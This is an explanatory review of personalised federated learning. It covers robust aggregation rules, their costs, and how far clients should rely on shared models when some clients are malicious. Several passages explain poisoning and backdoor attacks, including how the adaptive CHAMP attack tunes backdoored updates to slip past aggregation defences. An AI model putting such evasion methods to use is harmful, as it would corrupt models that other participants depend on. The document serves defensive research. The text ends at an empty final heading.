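# Robustness, privacy and efficiency in defences for large-scale personalised federated learning

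## What is personalised federated learning, and what is traded against what?

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that many parties hold separately, without moving the data. Each party, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends a central server only its update, the change training made to the model's parameters. The server combines the updates into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, where the useful data include everything people type. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) reports that Google later used the technique in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in QuickType, and lists proposed uses in medicine, finance and manufacturing.

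In personalised federated learning, the clients still train together, but each ends up with its own model, fitted to its data. For example, a keyboard model can adapt to one person's vocabulary while drawing on what millions of others have typed.

Federated learning can be attacked even though clients keep their own data. A client can send a harmful update, the server can search the updates for traces of private records, and an outsider can try to make the trained model give wrong outputs. Defences exist against each of these attacks, but each one reduces accuracy or uses more computing time, memory or network traffic.

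### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm is federated averaging. In each round, the server sends the current parameters w to a random subset of clients. Each chosen client splits its data into small batches and, for every batch b, replaces w with w − η∇ℓ(w; b), where the loss ℓ measures the model's error on the batch and η is the step size. After a few passes over its data, the client sends back its updated parameters. The server averages the clients' parameters, giving more weight to clients with more examples, and starts the next round from that average.

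With n clients, mᵢ examples at client i and m examples in all, the aim is to minimise

F(w) = Σᵢ (mᵢ/m) Fᵢ(w),

where Fᵢ(w) is the average loss of the parameters w on client i's data.

If every client took a single gradient step on all its data, averaging would equal one step of gradient descent on the pooled data, and training would need many rounds. Phones have spare computing power but slow connections, so McMahan and colleagues let each client take many steps between messages, which cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. This works only because all clients start each round from the same w. When they trained two digit-recognition models and averaged their parameters, the average was much worse than either model if the two had started from different random points, but better than both if they had started from the same point.

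A single client can move a plain average almost anywhere by multiplying its update by a large enough number. Many defences therefore replace the average with a robust aggregation rule, which limits the influence of any minority of clients.

### Two ways to personalise

Clients' data differ, so a single model can serve many of them badly. *FedBN* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of hospitals that treat similar cancers but whose scanners produce images with different contrast and intensity. Such differences are called heterogeneity. It is usually measured by G², the average squared distance between the honest clients' gradients and their mean, which is zero when those gradients are identical.

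Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Shared Representations for Personalized Federated Learning*, analyse a simple case in which the harm can be calculated exactly. Suppose every client's labels follow a linear rule with two parts. All clients share a projection that reduces d input features to a handful, and each client has its own short weight vector. The best single model then uses the average of the clients' weight vectors. Its error on a given client depends on how far that client's vector lies from the average, and more data does not remove it. A client that trains alone avoids this error but needs a number of examples proportional to d. If n clients learn the projection together and each keeps its own weight vector, the requirement falls to roughly d/n + log n examples per client, leaving out constants and a factor for the precision wanted. This is the basic case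 for personalisation, in which clients benefit from cooperating on what they have in common without having to agree on everything.

One way to allow disagreement is full sharing, in which clients send the server a complete set of parameters but keep a separate model for their own use. Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, train the shared model w\* by federated averaging, or any other federated method, and have each client look for a personalised model vᵢ that minimises

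Fᵢ(vᵢ) + (λ/2)‖vᵢ − w\*‖².

The second term penalises distance from the shared model. The client trains alone when λ = 0, and its model approaches the shared one as λ grows. In each round, a Ditto client computes its ordinary update for the server, then takes some further steps on vᵢ using the gradient of its own loss plus a pull of strength λ towards the latest w. The client never sends vᵢ, so Ditto adds nothing to the traffic, but the client has to train and store a second model. A small λ also lets an honest client move away from w\* if malicious clients have corrupted it, though the client then learns less from everyone else.

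Dinh, Tran and Nguyen (2020), in *Personalized Federated Learning with Moreau Envelopes*, use the same penalty in a method called pFedMe, but there the personalised models also shape the shared one. The server looks for the w that minimises the average over clients of

min over θᵢ of { Fᵢ(θᵢ) + (λ/2)‖θᵢ − w‖² },

so w becomes a good point to stay near, which need not be a good model for anyone. In practice a client solves the inner problem approximately to get θᵢ, moves its copy of w a little way towards θᵢ, repeats this several times and sends the resulting w. Solving the inner problem takes K gradient computations where federated averaging takes one, so the client's computation is K times as large.

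The alternative is partial sharing, in which some parameters never leave the client. In FedRep, by Collins and colleagues, the private part is the head, the last layer or layers, which turn the network's internal representation of an input into a label. The layers that produce the representation are shared. A client receives the shared layers and trains its head for many steps with those layers fixed. It then trains the shared layers for some steps with the head fixed, and sends back only the shared layers for averaging. A new client can take the finished shared layers and needs only enough data to fit a head.

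FedBN keeps each client's batch-normalisation layers private. These layers rescale the signals inside a network according to the mean and spread of the data passing through. Everything else goes through standard federated averaging. Li and colleagues show why with a toy problem in which clients' inputs differ only in their spread. Averaging both the weights and the normalisation parameters gave a large error, while averaging only the weights and letting each client keep its own normalisation worked very well.

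The word "partial" can mislead, because the private part is small in both methods and most of the model is still sent to the server in every round. This limits the reduction in traffic and leaves a curious server plenty to inspect.

All four methods also assume that each client returns for many rounds and resumes training its private head or private vᵢ from where it left off, which does not always happen. Avent and colleagues note that in training across phones, a given device will probably take part only once. Such a device can still fit its private part to the finished shared model. However, Li and colleagues found that Ditto's alternating procedure tended to produce better personalised models than fine-tuning afterwards, especially when attackers had corrupted the shared model.

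### Many clients, large models

"Large-scale" has two senses in this field, one of which concerns the number of clients. In cross-device training, the clients are phones or other small devices. Avent and colleagues put the typical population at a million to ten billion, from which the server picks 50 to 5,000 per round, for 500 to 10,000 rounds. Devices are often offline, and at least 5% of those picked can be expected to drop out mid-round. In cross-silo training, the clients are organisations, typically 2 to 100 of them, with reliable machines that take part in nearly every round.

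The other sense concerns the size of the model. A large language model has billions of parameters, and most clients cannot send all of them every round. The usual remedy is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced for centralised fine-tuning. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA. If W₀ is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is a small number such as 4 or 8. Training changes only A and B, which together form the adapter. B starts at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as before. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file stored for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

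Adapters suit personalisation well because clients can share one frozen model and differ only in a small file of adapter weights. *A Survey on Foundation Models for Personalized Federated Intelligence* (Qiao, Le and colleagues, 2025) cites tests of the FATE-LLM system. In those tests, clients that trained adapters together generally did better than clients that fine-tuned on their own, and they sent 0.058% of the parameters that full fine-tuning would have required.

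This example shows the orders of magnitude for a language model with about 7 billion weights in 32 layers of width 4,096. The model has rank-8 adapters on two matrices in each layer, the query and value matrices of the attention mechanism (the part of the model that relates the words of a text to each other). *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives an adapter's parameter count as its rank times the matrix's total number of inputs and outputs, which is 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 for one matrix and 4.19 million for all 64. The upload speed in the table is the limit that McMahan and colleagues assumed for phones in 2016, and 500 rounds is the low end of the cross-device range.

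| | Rank-8 adapters | All weights |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters sent per round | 4.19 million | about 7 billion |
| Size at 16 bits per parameter | 8.4 MB | about 14 GB |
| Upload time at 1 MB per second | 8.4 seconds | about 3.9 hours |
| One client's uploads over 500 rounds | 4.2 GB | about 7 TB |

Training only the adapters reduces memory use less than it reduces traffic, because the client still has to load the 14 GB of frozen weights. This suits a hospital's server better than a phone. The memory saving comes from the optimiser, which stores values only for the parameters being trained. Adam, a common training algorithm, keeps two running averages per trained parameter. At 32 bits each, these would take another 56 GB for the full model and about 34 MB for the adapters.

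### Who attacks, and how

A malicious client can send the server anything. It also receives the shared model in the rounds it joins, so it can inspect the parameters before deciding what to send. Analyses usually assume that f of the n clients are malicious and may work together. Avent and colleagues point out that an attacker with a single client may be insignificant among millions of phones but have an enormous effect among a few organisations.

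A curious server follows the protocol but tries to learn private data from what it receives. A malicious server also breaks the protocol to get that data, for instance by sending out a doctored model. An outsider may take no part in training. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, count both eavesdroppers on the connection and ordinary users of the finished model as outsiders. Any attacker is hardest to defend against when adaptive, which means they know the defence and design the attack around it.

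Poisoning means corrupting data or updates during training to damage the resulting model. An attacker can flip the labels in a client's data and let training run as normal, or write the update directly. Writing the update directly gives the attacker more power, because they can send any update that corrupted data could produce.

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model during training that appears only when an input carries a trigger. In an example from Avent and colleagues, the attacker adds a small visual mark to pictures of green cars and trains the model to label them as birds. Accuracy on unmarked pictures stays high, so an ordinary test does not reveal the backdoor.

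Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker alters slightly at the time of use to make the model err. They work even on models that nobody has tampered with. The main defence, adversarial training, generates such inputs during training and teaches the model to resist them, which multiplies the computation each client must do.

Inference attacks try to learn about the training data rather than change the model's behaviour. Gradient inversion reconstructs training examples from an update, while membership inference tells whether a particular record was in the training set. Sometimes the data can be read directly from the gradient. McMahan and colleagues noted that if a text model's inputs are simple word counts, the non-zero entries of a gradient show exactly which words the user typed.

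### How to measure each side

Accuracy in personalised federated learning usually means the average test accuracy over honest clients, each using its own model on its own data. Li and colleagues similarly measure robustness to poisoning as the mean performance on honest devices after training under attack. They also report how much performance varies across devices, because an average can hide a few clients for whom the model barely works. The measure for backdoors is the attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. A defence has to lower that rate without lowering ordinary accuracy much. The measure for adversarial examples is accuracy on the altered inputs, which means little unless one knows how large an alteration the tester allowed and how hard the tester searched for alterations that fool the model.

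Differential privacy is a formal measure of privacy. It guarantees that one record's or one user's data changes the distribution of outputs only slightly. The number ε bounds this change, so a smaller ε means a stronger guarantee. Two values of ε are comparable only if they apply to the same unit of data and the same observer. Protecting a user's whole history is harder than protecting one message. Avent and colleagues describe systems that offer one ε against the server's administrator and a smaller one against analysts who see only the results.

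Total communication is the number of bytes sent per round times the number of rounds. *Strategies for Improving Communication Efficiency in Distributed and Federated Learning* (Yi, 2025) plots progress against the bits each client has sent and compares methods by the total communication they need to reach a target accuracy. Counting only bytes per round would miss the extra rounds needed by a defence that slows learning without changing message size. Computation and memory matter mostly on the client, because clients with too little of either cannot take part.

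Improving one of these measures usually worsens another. Differential privacy adds noise, which lowers accuracy. A rule that discards unusual updates also discards those of honest clients with unusual data, a conflict that Li and colleagues trace to heterogeneity. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that protects privacy by showing the server only the sum of the updates, which also hides harmful updates. In *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a survey of more than 200 papers, Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) conclude that differences between clients' data, which are the reason for personalising, undermine both differential privacy and robust aggregation.

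In their survey, revised in 2026, Qiao and colleagues write that current methods do not fully resolve the underlying attacks but show potential for balancing robustness and efficiency, which makes them "relatively suitable" for personalised federated settings with large models. This sentence closes their discussion of inference attacks, just after adversarial examples, backdoors and poisoning, and seems to cover all four. However, they discuss the defences one at a time and do not compare them against a common attacker or a common budget. The balance would need to hold when a single system faces several of these attacks together, with clients whose data differ and an attacker who knows the published defences.

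## Why does filtering out unusual updates fail when honest clients differ?

With plain averaging, one malicious client can choose the result. Suppose seven clients each send a single number, the six honest ones all send 1, and the attacker wants the average to be −1. The attacker sends −13, because (6 − 13)/7 = −1. Changing the clients' weights does not help, since the attacker can scale the message to make up for a small weight. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no linear combination of the clients' updates tolerates even one malicious client. ("Byzantine" is the field's word for a participant who may send anything.)

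Most robust aggregation rules aim to stop untargeted poisoning, in which the attacker wants the model to make mistakes on as many inputs as possible.

### How the rules work

With the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, the server sorts the n values it has received for each model parameter, drops the f largest and f smallest, and averages the rest. The coordinate-wise median keeps only the middle value. Either rule would have excluded the −13.

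Blanchard and colleagues' rule, Krum, compares whole updates. For each update, the server finds the n − f − 2 nearest other updates and adds up the squared distances to them. The update with the smallest sum becomes the new shared update, and the server discards the rest. MultiKrum averages the m updates with the smallest sums, so it uses more of the honest clients' work.

The geometric median is the point v with the smallest total distance Σᵢ‖v − xᵢ‖ to the updates xᵢ. In one dimension, it is the ordinary median. Because the distances are not squared, an update far away pulls on v no harder than one nearby. There is no formula for v, so the server approximates it in several passes over the updates.

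Two further methods prepare the updates before the server applies one of these rules. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) presents nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, including itself. This usually brings honest updates closer together, which makes the next step easier. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) presents bucketing, in which the server randomly sorts clients into groups of s and averages each group. This cuts the variance by a factor of s, but one malicious member spoils a whole group, so the malicious share can grow by the same factor. With groups of two, attackers who control a quarter of the clients may spoil half of the groups.

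### Seven clients in one dimension

The table applies these rules to seven clients, two of them malicious. The malicious clients send the same numbers in both columns, and only the honest clients' numbers change. The right-hand column uses a construction from *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026).

| | Honest clients agree | Honest clients differ |
|---|---|---|
| Honest updates | −0.1, 0, 0, 0, 0.1 | −1, −1, 0, 0, 0 |
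| Malicious updates | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99, 0.99 |
| **Average of the honest updates** | **0** | **−0.40** |
| Plain average of all seven | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.03 | 0 |
| Median or geometric median | 0 | 0 |
| Krum | 0 | 0 |
| MultiKrum, m = 5 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Mixing, then median | 0 | 0.40 |

Every robust rule gives the right answer, or close to it, when the honest clients agree, but they all miss it when those clients differ. The medians, the trimmed mean and Krum keep the attackers out but also ignore the two honest clients at −1. If those two clients were hospitals with an unusual scanner, the shared model would learn nothing from them.

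MultiKrum does worse. The squared distances to the three nearest neighbours add up to 2 for each honest client at −1 but only 1.96 for each attacker, so MultiKrum drops the honest pair and keeps both attackers. Its update has the right size but the wrong sign. Mixing fails for a similar reason. A client at 0 is 0.99 away from the attackers and 1 away from the honest pair, so its five nearest updates include both attackers. Plain averaging would have been more accurate than either method, but only because these attackers chose their updates to get past a filter.

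In the mimic attack, which Karimireddy and colleagues designed, all malicious clients copy the update of one honest client, so they do not need to calculate their own. The server cannot filter out the copies without filtering out the original. In a test with handwritten digits spread unevenly among 25 clients, five of them malicious, plain averaging reached 92.7% accuracy, the geometric median 78.9%, the coordinate-wise median 64.3% and Krum 37.3%. All four methods stayed above 90% when every client had similar data.

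### The error that no rule can avoid

To compare rules, Allouah and colleagues defined (f, κ)-robustness. A rule F has this property if, for any n updates and any group S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²,

where the sum runs over S and x̄ is the average of S. The definition covers every possible S because the server does not know which clients are honest. In words, the squared error is at most κ times the variance of the honest updates. In the right-hand column above, the honest variance is 0.24. The median's squared error is 0.16, which is two thirds of the variance, and MultiKrum's is about 2.6 times the variance.

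No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). Suppose seven clients, two of them attackers, send the server −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. If the five clients at 0 are honest, the honest variance is zero and a robust rule must output exactly 0. But if two of the zeros come from attackers, the honest updates are −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, and their mean is −0.4. The server cannot distinguish the two cases, so a robust rule must output 0 in both. In the second case, its squared error is two thirds of the honest variance, which matches the bound f/(n − 2f) = 2/3.

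Bareilles and colleagues calculated how close Krum and MultiKrum come to this limit. With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, the limit is 0.125. They found that the smallest valid κ is between 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum, and between 0.5 and 2.6 for MultiKrum with m = 90. This was the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, nine years after its introduction, although practitioners had long preferred it to Krum. The trimmed mean has a κ of order f/n, which is the best possible order if the malicious share stays clearly below half. For Krum and both medians, κ does not fall towards zero as attackers become rare. Mixing corrects this by replacing a rule's κ with one of at most 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f).

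In training, the error in each round becomes a limit on how good the model can get. Suppose clients send full gradients for T rounds and the honest gradients have a spread of at most G² at every setting of the parameters. Allouah and colleagues proved that the server can then find parameters where the squared gradient of the honest clients' average loss is at most

4κG² + 4LΔ/T.

Here Δ is how far the starting loss lies above its lowest possible value, and L measures how quickly the gradients can change. More rounds shrink the last term but do not change 4κG². With the best rules, this remaining error is of order (f/n)·G², and Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee a smaller order. If a tenth of the clients are malicious, the unavoidable error is a tenth of the honest clients' spread, up to a constant factor. This error vanishes when G = 0, which is why these rules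 do well in tests where every client has similar data.

A fixed bound G² on the spread of honest gradients does not hold for some ordinary problems. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) give an example with two clients fitting a straight line, where the spread grows without limit as the parameter moves away from zero. They therefore let the spread be as large as G² + B²‖∇F‖², where ∇F is the average honest gradient. Under this assumption, training can break down once the malicious share of clients reaches 1/(2 + B²), which is one half when B = 0 and a quarter when B² = 2. They also trained a digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding images of a single digit. All four rules they tried, each with mixing, failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious.

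The limit is less severe if one model can fit every client. Karimireddy and colleagues showed that training can then reach an exact optimum despite some attackers, because every honest client's gradient shrinks to zero at that optimum. Large models may come close to fitting every client. If no single model can, the error remains in the shared model, and a personalised client can avoid it only by relying less on that model.

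### Attackers who know the rule

*Fall of Empires* (2019) shows that attackers can make the median move the model the wrong way even when it picks an honest client's value. Suppose three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of the five is −0.1, which has the opposite sign to the honest average. Against Krum, the attackers all send the honest average multiplied by a small negative number. Their updates are identical and close to the honest ones, so Krum can choose one of them. Another attack, A Little Is Enough, adds a small bias each round that is hard to notice at the time but builds up over many rounds.

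An attacker can also search for the malicious updates that push the rule's output furthest in the wrong direction. In the *FLTrust* tests (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), an attack of this kind on Krum raised a digit classifier's error from 10% to 90%.

The next table gives each rule's accuracy in *Fixing by Mixing* under the worst of five attacks. The experiment used 17 clients, four of them malicious, with digits spread very unevenly among the clients. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98.0% accuracy.

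| Worst accuracy over five attacks | Rule alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

Krum alone was no more accurate than guessing among ten digits. Although mixing failed in the seven-client example, here it made every rule much more accurate. The best combination still lost 19 points. These figures are somewhat generous because they record the highest accuracy at any point in training, and a real server may not be able to identify that point.

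Studies of these rules use different datasets, attacks and ways of dividing the data, which Raj and colleagues say makes the rules hard to compare. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source toolkit that runs many rules and attacks under the same conditions. For some attacks, it tries different strengths and keeps the most damaging one. It then reports each rule's worst result, but only across the attacks the user has listed. Its built-in benchmark trains one shared model by federated averaging or distributed gradient descent, so it does not directly test personalised models.

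CHAMP, which McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani (2025) describe in *Stealth by Conformity*, adapts during training without knowing which rule the server uses. Its goal is a backdoor. In each round, the attacker trains six small reference models on their own data, three with the backdoor and three without, and then trains a classifier to tell the two kinds apart by their outputs. Applying the classifier to the latest shared model gives an estimate, between 0 and 1, of how far the last malicious update got through. The attacker then trains the next update on

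backdoor loss + α × distance from the shared model,

where α is 1 minus the average of recent estimates. If the server seems to be rejecting the updates, α rises and the next update looks more ordinary. If they are getting through, α falls and the attack becomes stronger.

McGaughey and colleagues report that CHAMP raised the attack success rate by an average of 47.07 percentage points against nine rules on two image datasets, from about 25% with an ordinary backdoor attack to about 72%. The increase varied widely between rules. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, success rose from 3% to 100% against Krum and from 1% to 83% against MultiKrum. Rules that accept or reject whole updates were the most exposed, and once Krum selects the attacker's update, that update replaces everyone else's. Against the median and trimmed mean, CHAMP gained 11 to 14 points on CIFAR-10 and nothing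 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The geometric median had already failed against the ordinary attack.

The 47 points come from choosing the best of three distance measures for each rule, which a blind attacker could not do. But using one measure, the Huber loss, against all nine rules would still have gained 38 points on CIFAR-10, compared with 43 for the best choices. The test had only ten clients, one of them malicious and present in every round, which is closer to a group of hospitals than to millions of phones. All ten had similar data, so the attack did not rely on differences between honest clients, which can help an attacker further. Zawad, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Curse or Redemption?*, found that honest clients with unusual data overfit to it, and their updates can then resemble backdoored ones.

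### A trusted dataset on the server

The server could judge updates better if it had some reliable data of its own. In FLTrust, the server collects a small clean dataset (fewer than 100 examples can be enough) and trains on it each round to get its own update g₀. It gives each client's update gᵢ a trust score equal to the cosine of the angle between gᵢ and g₀, or zero if the cosine is negative, so updates pointing away from g₀ are ignored. It then rescales every update to the length of g₀, so that clients can't gain influence by sending larger updates, and averages them weighted by their trust scores.

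Unlike rules that only compare clients with each other, this can work even when most clients are malicious. Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust against an attacker who knew everything about the system and optimised the attack for this defence. With 60% of the clients malicious, a digit classifier had an error of 4%, the same as federated averaging without an attack.

FLTrust's proof assumes that every client's data and the server's data come from one distribution, whereas personalised federated learning is designed for clients whose data come from different distributions. In the paper's experiments, FLTrust kept working as long as the server's data did not differ too much from the clients' data overall. However, data that represent the whole population well can still misrepresent one client. In the right-hand column of the seven-client example, a server whose own update was positive would give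 the honest pair at −1 no weight and the two attackers full weight. The proof's guarantee is also weak for large models, because its error bound grows with √(d/m₀), where d is the number of parameters and m₀ the number of trusted examples. For 4.19 million adapter parameters and 100 examples, that factor is about 200.

Someone also has to supply the data. Cao and colleagues mention that Google had employees type on its Gboard keyboard for this purpose, but a server that coordinates hospitals may have no patient data of its own. *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reduces the need for real examples by adding synthetic ones to a small clean set. These synthetic examples probably resemble the data the server already has, so they may not help a client whose data look different.

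### What the rules cost

Krum, MultiKrum and mixing compute the distance between every pair of updates, which takes about n²d/2 coordinate comparisons per round. The table applies this formula to the language model from the previous section, both for its 4.19 million adapter parameters and for all of its roughly 7 billion weights.

| Per round, on the server | 100 clients | 10,000 clients |
|---|---|---|
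| Pairwise comparisons, adapters | 2.1 × 10¹⁰ | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Pairwise comparisons, all weights | 3.5 × 10¹³ | 3.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| One pass over the updates, adapters | 4.2 × 10⁸ | 4.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| One pass over the updates, all weights | 7 × 10¹¹ | 7 × 10¹³ |
| Storage for the updates, adapters | 0.84 GB | 84 GB |
| Storage for the updates, all weights | 1.4 TB | 140 TB |

A server that makes a trillion comparisons per second would need a fraction of a second per round for 100 clients that send only adapters, and three and a half minutes for 10,000. If those 10,000 clients sent all their weights, a round would take four days. Pairwise rules therefore need little computation when the clients are a few organisations, and they are still possible for thousands of phones that send only adapters. Most of these rules also need more storage than a plain average, because the server has to keep the separate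 updates instead of a running total. The clients do no extra work and send no extra data.

Computation grows linearly with the number of clients for the coordinate-wise median, each pass of the geometric median, and FLTrust (excluding the server's own training). The trimmed mean is only slightly slower, taking time of order dn log n. Adding mixing to any of them brings back the pairwise computation. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) similarly argues that preparatory steps such as mixing and bucketing add computation and can lower the share of attackers a rule withstands.

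The linear rules can also lose accuracy when nobody attacks. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 20 honest clients, using data in which some digits were much rarer than others and clients held different digits. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, the geometric median 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median 80.4%. Krum, a pairwise rule, lost 9 points compared with averaging. The models had learned only the two or three most common digits. When the clients had similar data, none of the three rules lost much more than a point.

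Centred clipping, another linear rule, lost nothing in the same test. The server starts from a guess of the average, shortens any update that lies further from the guess than a chosen radius, and then averages. Unusual clients keep some influence because the server shortens their updates instead of discarding them. Centred clipping also came within about a point of plain averaging under the mimic attack. It was not among the nine rules that McGaughey and colleagues attacked with CHAMP.

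## How much should a client rely on others when some of them are malicious?

Robust aggregation leaves an error in the shared model that grows with the share of malicious clients and with the differences between honest ones. A client can limit the damage by giving the shared model less weight, but it then learns less from the honest clients too. Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, worked out the best balance. In their setting, client i minimises

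(1 − λ)·Lᵢ(θ) + λ·L_H(θ),

where Lᵢ is the average loss of the model θ on client i's own data and L_H is the average loss over all honest clients. The number λ is the collaboration level. At λ = 0 the client learns alone, and at λ = 1 it takes part in ordinary robust federated learning. *Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning* (2020) had analysed the same mixture without malicious clients. With them, nobody can compute L_H, because nobody knows who is honest, so the client has to approximate its gradient with a robust aggregation rule.

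### The best level for estimating a mean

The trade-off is easiest to see when each client only wants to know the mean of its own data. Suppose every client has m numbers with variance σ². Client i takes their average and mixes it with F, the server's robust aggregate of all the clients' averages:

estimate = (1 − λ)·(own average) + λ·F.

The client's own average contains sampling noise with variance σ²/m. This is the difficulty of the local task, which is high when the data are noisy or few. The average over many honest clients has almost no sampling noise, but it misses client i's true mean by Dᵢ, the distance between that mean and the average of the honest clients' true means. F also differs from the honest average. By (f, κ)-robustness, its squared error is at most κ times the spread of the honest clients' averages, which is Δ² + σ²/m if their true means have variance Δ². With many honest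 clients and up to a constant factor of 3, the expected squared error of the estimate is then at most

(1 − λ)²·σ²/m + λ²·[Dᵢ² + κ(Δ² + σ²/m)].

Raising λ shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best level:

λ* = (σ²/m) / [(1 + κ)·σ²/m + Dᵢ² + κΔ²].

In the default simulation of Allouah and colleagues, there are n = 600 clients, f = 100 of them malicious, and each has m = 20 numbers with standard deviation σ = 15, so σ²/m = 225/20 = 11.25. The honest clients' true means have standard deviation σ_h = 2, so Dᵢ² and Δ² are both about 4 on average. For κ, they use f/(n − 2f), the lowest value that any rule can have, which is 100/400 = 0.25. This gives

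λ* = 11.25 / (1.25 × 11.25 + 4 + 0.25 × 4) ≈ 0.59.

A κ of 0.2 would give 0.61, so a small error in κ has little effect. In the next table, one quantity changes at a time and the others stay at their defaults.

| Quantity changed | Values | λ* |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious clients, f | 0, 50, 100, 150 | 0.74, 0.67, 0.59, 0.49 |
| Spread of honest means, σ_h | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.80, 0.73, 0.59, 0.44, 0.33 |
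| Numbers per client, m | 5, 20, 100, 1,000 | 0.73, 0.59, 0.29, 0.04 |

A client with 1,000 numbers has little reason to collaborate, and that would be true even without attackers, when λ* would be 0.05.

The bound is quadratic in λ and has the same value at 2λ* as at zero, so any collaboration level between 0 and 2λ* improves on learning alone (λ = 0). Full collaboration (λ = 1) does so only if λ* is above one half. At λ*, the bound is (1 − λ*) times its value for learning alone.

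In simulations by Allouah and colleagues, the λ with the lowest error followed the same trends as the formula. They used the trimmed mean with nearest-neighbour mixing, against attackers who flipped the sign of their values. With 150 malicious clients, the best λ gave half the error of learning alone, which is almost exactly the reduction in the bound (1 − 0.49 = 0.51).

### When learning alone is best

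For classification, the mixing happens during training. At every step, client i sends its current model to all the others, receives their gradients, aggregates these robustly into R and updates its model using (1 − λ)·(own gradient) + λR. Allouah and colleagues prove a guarantee for this procedure if fewer than half of the clients are malicious, the server is trustworthy, the honest gradients have a spread of at most G², and the loss is strongly convex. The last condition excludes neural networks, because it requires the loss to curve upwards everywhere and have a single lowest point.

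Under these assumptions, attackers add an error of order λ²κG², so halving λ cuts their effect to a quarter. Differences between client i's data and everyone else's add an error proportional to λΦ, where Φ limits how far a model's expected loss can differ between the two. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the best level is

λ* ≈ (√(P/m) − Φ) / ((f/n)·G²),

or the nearer of 0 and 1 if the result falls outside that range. P is the model's pseudo-dimension, which measures how complicated a pattern it can fit and therefore how much data it needs.

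Learning alone is best when Φ is at least √(P/m). The number of attackers does not affect this threshold, only how much a client should collaborate below it. The threshold does depend on how much data the client has, and a client with 100 times as many examples stops benefiting from collaboration at a tenth of the difference. But both formulas minimise an upper bound on the error, so a λ* of zero means that learning alone gives the best guarantee, and some collaboration might still help in practice.

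The experiments used 20 clients and the sign-flipping attack, which is much simpler than the adaptive attacks that break many robust rules. The tasks included detecting phishing with logistic regression and classifying handwritten digits with a neural network, which the proof does not cover. With nine malicious clients, full collaboration ended below 50% accuracy on the clients' own test data. This is unsurprising because f/(n − 2f) is then 4.5, so even the best possible rule may have a squared error of 4.5 times the honest variance. With three or six malicious clients and little data per client, a collaboration level strictly between 0 and 1 gave the best accuracy on digits. On the phishing task, the more data clients had, the fewer attackers it took to make learning alone better than full collaboration.

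### Which clients gain least

Clients far from the average gain least from relying on others. In the default mean-estimation example, a client whose true mean equals the average of the honest means should use λ = 0.75, which cuts the bound by three quarters. A client two standard deviations away should use 0.36, and a client three standard deviations away should use 0.22. If all clients used 0.59, those more than about 2.4 standard deviations away would have a higher bound than if they learned alone. With normally distributed means, this would affect about eight of the 500 honest clients.

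Attackers can also target particular clients. *Robust Federated Personalised Mean Estimation for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (Managoli, Prabhakaran and Diggavi, 2025) studies clients that belong to k equally common groups. Each client has one observation with variance 1 and tries to estimate its group's mean. The server drops observations that have few others nearby, clusters the rest and estimates each cluster's mean with a median. It also counts how many more observations each cluster has than honest clients should produce, since a surplus suggests attackers. Each client then combines its own observation with the nearest cluster's estimate, giving that estimate less weight if the surplus is large.

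A client that learns alone has an expected squared error of 1. If there are c malicious clients for every k honest ones, no method can guarantee an average error below about 0.2·c/k, and this method achieves roughly c/k when there are many clients. With 100 malicious and 500 honest clients, the lowest average error that can be guaranteed is therefore between about 0.04 and 0.2. The attackers' best strategy in the lower-bound proof is to concentrate on a few groups, whose members then have to fall back on their own observations, while most other clients get a very good estimate. So attackers can make collaboration useless for any one client they pick, even though the average client gains. The proof assumes that the groups' means are more than 13 standard deviations apart, and the server needs to know c and k.

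### Choosing λ without knowing the attackers

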